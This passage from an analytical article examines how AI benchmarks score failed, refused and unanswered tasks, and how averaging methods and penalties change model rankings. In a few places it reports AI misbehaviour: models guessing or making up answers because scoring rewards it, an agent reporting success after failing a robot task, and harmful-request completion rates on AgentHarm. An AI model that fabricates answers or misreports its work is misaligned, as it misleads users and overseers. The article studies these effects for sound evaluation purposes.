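The fast_2 score stays the same because the agent never reached 2× on the hard tasks. One threshold is therefore not enough, and two thresholds can rank agents differently. In Accelerate Bench, where agents speed up 32 scientific programs, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra reached 1.25× on 24 tasks and Hy3 on only 12, but Hy3 reached 10× on three tasks and GPT-6.1 Terra on only one.

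### Averages that leave out failed programs

The reversal also occurs in published results. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of generating kernels on 176 tasks and averaged the speedups over correct kernels only. One method solved no tasks, so it has no average. For the other four, ranking by speedup exactly reverses the ranking by correctness. The last two columns are derived, assuming the published averages are arithmetic means.

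| Method | Correct | Speedup, correct only | Failures count as 0 | Failures count as 1× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelAgent | 10.8% | 1.41× | 0.15× | 1.04× |
| AutoTriton | 17.0% | 1.35× | 0.23× | 1.06× |
| Claude | 22.7% | 1.26× | 0.29× | 1.06× |
| GEAK | 30.7% | 1.15× | 0.35× | 1.05× |

Counting failures as 0 puts GEAK first, mainly because it solves the most tasks. Counting them as 1× gives the methods nearly equal scores, which is probably the most useful result for someone who can fall back on PyTorch. GEAK's speed ranking is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives its final speedup as 1.44×, which would put it first on both speed and correctness.

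The 1.44× comes from an experiment where GEAK revised its kernels over several rounds. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Wang and colleagues conclude that revision improves correctness but not performance. However, the average could have fallen without any kernel becoming slower, because newly correct kernels averaged only 1.16× in one round and 1.32× in the next. If the original 32 kernels stayed at 1.58×, adding 22 with those speedups would bring the average to between 1.41× and 1.47×. With failures counted as 1×, the average over all tasks rises from 1.105× to 1.135× (both derived).

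### The value of a failure depends on the mean

There are three common ways to average speedups. The *arithmetic mean* adds n speedups and divides by n. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the nth root. The *harmonic mean* divides n by the sum of 1/speedup.

*KernelGenBench* (2026) gives the example of one program that becomes twice as fast and another that becomes half as fast. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 1.25×, which suggests an improvement. The geometric mean is 1× because the two changes cancel, and the harmonic mean is 0.8×. If each program originally took an hour, the two now take 2.5 hours instead of 2, which is 0.8× the original speed. The harmonic mean is therefore the right average for total running time when all tasks originally take equally long.

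A zero ruins two of these means. A product with a zero in it is zero, so a single failure gives a geometric mean of zero whatever the agent does on the other tasks. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, and it approaches zero as the failed task's value does. Replacing the zero with a very small number only makes the score depend on how small that number is. Suppose an agent reaches 2× on 99 tasks and fails one:

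| Value of the failed task | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.00× | 2.00× | 2.00× |
| 1× | 1.99× | 1.99× | 1.98× |
| 0.001× | 1.98× | 1.85× | 0.10× |
| 0 | 1.98× | 0 | 0 (limit) |

Current benchmarks combine these choices in different ways. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels inside complete AI models. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has agents speed up Python libraries and compares the agents with human experts. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) measures how quickly methods for training AI models reach a target.

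| Benchmark or paper | Failed task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| KernelGenBench | Left out | Geometric |
| FastKernels | Left out, with a separate penalty | Geometric |
| Accelerate Bench, main score | 0% of running time saved | Arithmetic |
| Accelerate Bench, second score | 1× | Geometric |
| SWE-fficiency | Speed of the original code, relative to the expert's | Harmonic |
| Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms | 0 | Arithmetic |

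According to Epoch AI, AlgoTune, a benchmark of 154 numerical programs, uses the harmonic mean of the speedups on all tasks as its score, and 1× means no improvement. The published results mark some tasks N/A, but Epoch AI doesn't explain in its summary how these affect the mean. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* converts the results to pass/fail instead, where a speedup of at least 1.0 passes and a slower program or an N/A fails.

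That threshold is very sensitive to timing noise. When Liu and colleagues timed the 32 unmodified programs of Accelerate Bench as if agents had submitted them, the results ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, and 14 of the 32 would have passed at 1.0 (derived). Noise can also produce undeserved failures. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested the 102 reference solutions of GSO, another optimization benchmark, and 13 failed because their speed advantage was inconsistent. An agent could score zero on those tasks with a solution as good as the reference.

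### A separate penalty for failures

FastKernels shows clearly how an average over successful tasks can rise as more tasks fail. Codex wrote replacements for 21 large building blocks of AI models. Tested one at a time, 19 were correct, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.92×. Oliaro and colleagues then combined the successful ones with Codex's replacements for smaller components. Only five still worked, but their mean speedup was 5.79×. If every failed block had kept its original code and counted as 1×, the mean over all 21 would have fallen from about 2.6× to 1.5× (derived).

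To prevent this, the benchmark's leaderboard multiplies the speedup on working models by coverage, here the share of AI models that still give valid output, and by an average correctness score. A harness called KDA scores 1.11 and Claude Code scores 0.35, although their speedups on working models are similar, at 1.13× and 1.09×. KDA's kernels worked in all 11 test models, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

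A model with badly wrong output lowers both coverage and correctness, so multiplying them penalises the same failure twice. Without the correctness factor, the scores would be 1.13 and 0.57. If the failed models went back to their original kernels, the speedups would be 1.13× and about 1.05× (all derived). KDA always leads, but its lead ranges from 8% with the original kernels restored to threefold with the full product. The threefold lead makes sense only if a broken model is much worse for the user than an unimproved one.

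### Two winners on Accelerate Bench

The main score of Accelerate Bench is the average share of running time saved. If the original program takes time B and the agent's takes time T, a correct and faster program earns 1 − T/B. A speedup of 2× earns 50%, 10× earns 90% and 100× earns 99%. Every other outcome earns zero. This matches the second score's fallback of 1×, since an unchanged program saves no time.

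| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time saved | 67.4% | 59.4% |
| Geometric mean speedup | 3.83× | 3.94× |
| Harmonic mean speedup (derived) | 3.07× | 2.46× |

Sonnet 5.5 saves more time on average, but Opus 5.5 has the higher geometric mean. Both scores treat failures the same way, so the reversal comes from how they average the results. Going from 10× to 100× adds 9 points to the share of time saved on a task, but it raises the geometric mean by the same factor as going from 1× to 10×. The geometric mean is therefore higher for Opus 5.5, which had five speedups of at least 10×, compared with four for Sonnet 5.5. The harmonic mean always ranks models in the same order as the main score, because it equals 1/(1 − average share of time saved) when failures and slowdowns count as 1×.

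Much of Sonnet 5.5's 8-point lead over Opus 5.5 comes from three tasks on which the provider's safety system stopped Opus 5.5. Liu and colleagues count these as failures. Opus 5.5 scores 65.6% on the other 29 tasks, but this isn't directly comparable with Sonnet 5.5's 67.4%, which covers all 32. The paper also reports that Opus 5.5 would score 65.2% overall if it were given Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks. Sonnet 5.5 must therefore have averaged about 62% on those three and 68.0% on the other 29 (derived). Its lead on the 29 tasks is only about 2.4 points, too small to mean much with one run per task.

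A zero on Accelerate Bench can mean that the agent broke the program or only that it made the program no faster. In an earlier version, 98 of 384 reported runs scored zero, and 39 of those produced a correct program that was no faster. Breaking a program that the agent could not have sped up therefore doesn't lower its score. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but scored 37.9%, below Kimi K3, which scored 42.5% with 28 correct programs. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) instead ranks programs by how many problems they solve and uses speed only to break ties, which would put Terra ahead of Kimi K3. Accelerate Bench's rule seems better if users test the new program before replacing the old one, and the paper's rule seems better if they don't.

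### When one failure dominates a harmonic mean

SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's. If the agent's code fails the tests, the task is scored as if the code were unchanged, a speedup of 1×, so a failure scores 0.2 where the expert achieved 5×. No failure scores below 0.001. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on 498 tasks.

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43%, but GPT-5.2 scored only 0.148 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.225. GPT-5.2 failed the tests only slightly more often, 11% to 9%, but the score is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. The sum of 1/score over all tasks is about 3,365 for GPT-5.2 and 2,213 for Opus 4.5, a difference of 1,152. A single task at 0.001 adds 1,000 to this sum (derived), so most of the gap could come from one task.

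The benchmark contains such tasks, including one where the expert made the program 249,000 times as fast. Ma and colleagues found that scores vary by less than 0.5% when they repeat the timing, and they take this as evidence that the ranking reflects real differences in ability. But each agent attempted each task only once, and repeating the timing doesn't show whether an agent would fail the same tasks again.

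The earlier version of Accelerate Bench shows how large this effect can be. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores relative to the best speedup that any agent had achieved on each task. On a task that involves solving a large system of equations, the best speedup was 89×. Kimi K3 was the only one of the twelve agents to submit an incorrect program for it. With a harmonic mean, that failure moved Kimi K3 from eleventh place to last, with a score of 0.21. If it had matched the best program on that task, it would have scored about 0.51 (derived).

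### Failed runs can look cheap

When the measure is cost or time, a quick failure can improve an agent's average. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) excludes one baseline's failed runs from that baseline's running times because they failed immediately. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robot agents whose runs ended when the agent failed a test task or gave up. They warn that failed runs can therefore use few steps, and prefer curves showing the share of runs that succeed within each step budget.

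Leaving out failed runs causes a different bias. The median number of tokens or minutes on solved tasks covers only what the agent could solve, which is often the easier tasks. An agent that stops solving hard tasks can then appear more efficient, just as it appeared faster in the KernelBench example. Figures restricted to tasks with a skill, as in the MUSE paper, also leave out the tasks that were hardest for the agent.

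The bias disappears if both agents solve everything. In one of Liang and colleagues' five simulated settings, their agent and a baseline each solved all five runs, and the baseline took slightly fewer steps on average (829, compared with 847). Across all settings, their agent solved 25 of 25 runs and the baselines solved 14 to 16.

*Cost per success* takes failures into account by dividing everything spent by the number of successes:

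**cost per success = total cost of all runs, including failures / number of successes**

This equals the average cost per run divided by the success rate. The calculation needs the average cost, because a median can't be multiplied back into a total. Accelerate Bench's earlier version reports average token use with failed runs included, so cost per success can be worked out in tokens:

| Agent | Tokens per task | Tokens per program at least 1.25× as fast (derived) | Tokens per program at least 2× as fast (derived) |
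|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 21 million | 167 million | 335 million |
| Kimi K3 | 37 million | 109 million | 239 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46 million | 106 million | 369 million |
| Hy4-Preview | 49 million | 88 million | 132 million |

Hy3 uses the fewest tokens per task, but Hy4-Preview uses the fewest per success. If success means a 2× speedup, DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls from second place to last. These figures are rough. Hy3 has only four successes at 1.25×, and a fifth would lower its tokens per success from 167 million to 134 million. The token counts include repeated and cached input, which providers often charge for at a lower rate, so they can't be converted directly into money.

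Cost per success is undefined for an agent that never succeeds. It also leaves out the cost of checking the work and any damage from undetected errors. It is not the expected cost of retrying a particular task until the agent succeeds, because the agent may never succeed at some tasks.

Cost per success can also favour an agent that avoids hard tasks. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks for $1 each and gives up on the other 40 at no cost. A second agent solves the same 60 for $1 each, then spends $5 on each of the other 40 and solves 15 of them. The first agent's cost per success is $1, and the second's is $3.47. But if a person has to finish every failed task at $50 each, completing all 100 tasks costs $2,060 with the first agent and $1,510 with the second.

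## Declined tasks: refusals in AgentHarm and unanswered questions in SimpleQA

An agent may decline a task because the request is harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. Benchmarks usually score a declined task as zero. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, zero is the best possible score, but a low average can come from either a capable agent that refuses or a willing agent that fails. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, zero is the lowest score, and accuracy over all questions gives it to both admissions of ignorance and wrong answers. Guessing can therefore only raise that accuracy, and a high average can come partly from guesses.

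### Two agents with almost the same harm score

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each request has four versions that differ in how much detail and help they give the agent, making 440 tasks. A task requires two to eight tools, such as web search and email, all of them harmless imitations. Grading uses mostly fixed checks and gives partial credit.

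The paper reports three numbers for each model:

- The *harm score* is the average over all tasks, including refused ones.
- The *refusal rate* is the share of tasks on which a second model, acting as judge, finds a refusal.
- The *non-refusal harm score* is the average over the remaining tasks.

If coverage means the share of tasks not refused, the first number is the all-task score and the third is the covered-task score. The paper also includes a harmless version of every request, which agents rarely refuse. These are the results on the 264 public test tasks when the user simply makes the request:

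| Model | Harm score | Refusal rate | Non-refusal harm score | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same harm score. Sonnet refused most requests and did nearly all of the work on the rest, while Llama refused fewer but did less than half of the work on those it accepted. Sonnet also scored higher on the harmless versions of the tasks, where refusals hardly affect the comparison, which confirms that it is the more capable agent.

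The two models therefore pose different risks. If they stopped refusing and did as well as they do on the harmless versions, Sonnet's harm score would rise to 82% and Llama's to 44%. If they kept refusing at the same rate but fully completed every task they accepted, Sonnet's score would be about 15% and Llama's about 30% (derived). Sonnet's developer mainly has to make sure its refusals are reliable, while Llama's developer needs to make the model refuse more often before releasing a more capable successor.

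A refused task can still score above zero. For GPT-4o, coverage times the non-refusal harm score is 46.0%, but the overall harm score is 48.4%, so the refused tasks must have averaged about 5% (derived). The judge reads all of the agent's messages, and an agent sometimes refuses after doing part of the task. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses AgentHarm, also reports harm and refusals separately and counts a task as refused if a refusal appears at any point.

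The non-refusal harm score can be an average over very few tasks. Sonnet's 91.0% comes from 39 tasks (derived), some of which are versions of the same request. On a private set of 132 tasks, Sonnet's harm score stayed close to the public result, at 12.0%, even though its refusal rate fell to 73.5% and its non-refusal harm score fell to 37.4%. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, handles small samples well. It reports a harm rate of 100% for Mistral-7B among the requests on which the model used its tool, but adds that there were only 23 such requests and gives a 95% interval of 85.7% to 100%.

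*SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, also measures refusals separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the direct harmful requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. Claude's refusals help explain why it completed fewer of these requests than other models.

An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect harm score but be useless, so harm scores need to appear alongside results on harmless tasks. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with benign security tasks.

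### Refusals on ordinary benchmarks

Refusals also affect benchmarks that aren't about harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable models have safety filters for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a filter flags a request, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a weaker fallback model. According to The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second on the science test GPQA Diamond when the fallback's answers counted, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

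Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to compare three treatments of refusals:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used a fallback | 23 of 267 | 195 of 262 |
| Score with the fallback's answers (backfill) | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with refusals as failures (zero-fill) | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score without those attempts (drop, derived) | 86.5% | 41.8% |

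The backfilled score is right for customers who have the fallback switched on, and the zero-filled score is right for those who don't. The 41.8% score, from 28 passes in the 67 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone, is harder to use. Attempts that used a fallback passed 16% of the time (derived), either because the fallback models are weaker or because those tasks are harder. The fallback models' scores on the tasks from the 67 attempts would help separate the two explanations.

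Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, makes that kind of comparison for Fable 5. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, it scored 22.8%, well ahead of its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, at 15.8%, and about level with GPT-5.5 at 23.8%.

The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 after leaving out 26 tasks that Fable 5 had refused and Opus 4.8 had finished. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 on the remaining 917 tasks, and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. These figures imply that if refusals had counted as zero, Opus 4.8 would have led overall if it averaged more than about 32 points on the 26 excluded tasks.

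The refusal rate also depends on the harness. In LatchBio's *when it answers fable 51 is strong*, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology benchmark in a harness called Pi, but only 16.8% in Claude Code. On another benchmark, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks, too few for a useful covered-task score. Many of the refusals came after the agent had started its analysis, so checking only the first reply would miss them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing software, records which model produced each response, so evaluators can separate the fallback model's work from the main model's.

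### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

In SimpleQA, the model decides whether it knows enough to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single short answer. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, but a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges.

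This gives two measures of accuracy, one over all questions and one over attempted questions only. They put these two models in opposite orders:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% (derived) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

If Sonnet had guessed on the 35% of questions it left unanswered and got one in ten of those right, its accuracy over all questions would have risen from 28.9% to 32.4%, but its accuracy over attempted questions would have fallen from 44.5% to 32.4%. For every 100 questions, users would have got 3.5 more correct answers and 31.5 more wrong ones.

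Wei and colleagues combine the two measures into an F-score, their harmonic mean, but warn that it can still reward guessing. With c correct answers, a attempts and N questions, the F-score is 2c/(N + a), so a guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score (derived). Sonnet's F-score was 35.0%, so it would gain on average from any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right. A revised version of the benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), still uses the F-score.

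### Why a zero for "I don't know" rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary benchmark scoring encourages models to make things up. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns none. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know, as long as its guesses have some chance of being right.

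Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine, including SWE-bench, score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that multiple-choice tests also reward guessing over abstaining, even when the model knows nothing. With four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with a confidence threshold t stated in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average gain from answering is then

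p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 80% means 4 points and 90% means 9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the 4-point penalty to products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It doesn't tell them about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they normally behave.

The argument shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not how much of models' guessing results from it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were released when right-or-wrong scoring was already standard, yet GPT-4o left 1% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. The developers' other choices must also matter a lot.

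For coding agents, the right penalty for a failure depends on how easily the user can detect it. A wrong fix matters little if the user's tests reject it at once, but it matters much more if somebody has to review it by hand or if it goes into use unnoticed.

### Recent scores with a penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

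100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

which is a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with a score of 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which puts its score at about −10 (derived).

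Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 43, although it had the highest accuracy, 67%. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

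Fable 5.2 still gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right (derived). Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions a model doesn't get right, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4%. But a model can easily get a low rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%.

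A penalty for wrong answers discourages blind guessing, but the score still depends on both coverage and accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) shows that a score of this type equals coverage times the difference between accuracy on answered questions and the threshold. AA-Omniscience has a threshold of 50%, and its published score is twice this product. A model that answers every question with 60% accuracy therefore scores 20, as does one that answers 40% of the questions with 75% accuracy (derived, ignoring partly correct answers).

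### Comparing accuracy at equal coverage

Reporting coverage and accuracy separately removes this ambiguity but may not show which model is better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

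Researchers in *selective prediction*, the study of systems that may decline to answer, deal with this by plotting accuracy against coverage, the share of answers kept. The system answers every question and gives each answer a confidence score. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. Accuracy usually falls as coverage rises. The evaluator can then compare two systems at the same coverage or over the whole curve.

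On SimpleQA, Sonnet attempted 65% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. To reach the same coverage, GPT-4o would have to withhold about a third of its answers, and it would match Sonnet's accuracy if 73% of the withheld answers were wrong. If it withheld answers at random, 61% of them would be wrong (the 73% and 61% are derived). A moderately useful confidence score would therefore be enough for GPT-4o to match Sonnet, so Sonnet's higher accuracy on attempted questions is weak evidence that it was the better model at that coverage.

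A model trained to decline questions has a fixed coverage, so it gives a single point rather than a curve. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained this way, using a method called TruthRL, with the original models at equal coverage. The original models answered every question and then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence scores. The TruthRL models made fewer errors because their answers were better, but they were no better at choosing what to decline. About 84% of the questions they declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for the original models using the best confidence score.

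The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the curve depends only on their order. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstate their confidence, but that answers with higher stated confidence are more often correct. They also asked each question 100 times and found that accuracy rises with the share of responses that give the most common answer.

Most agent benchmarks record whether a run passed but not how confident the agent was, so they provide one point per configuration. Confidence is also harder to measure for agents. Running an hours-long task a hundred times would be very expensive, and two correct fixes for the same bug can look different, so counting identical answers doesn't work.

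It would take fewer resources to ask the agent at the end of each run, before grading, how likely it is that it succeeded. Its answers may not be very informative, given how often Claude Opus 5 reported success after failing a robot task. But this problem would be visible in the curve, because accuracy would hardly change with coverage if the agent's confidence had little to do with its success.
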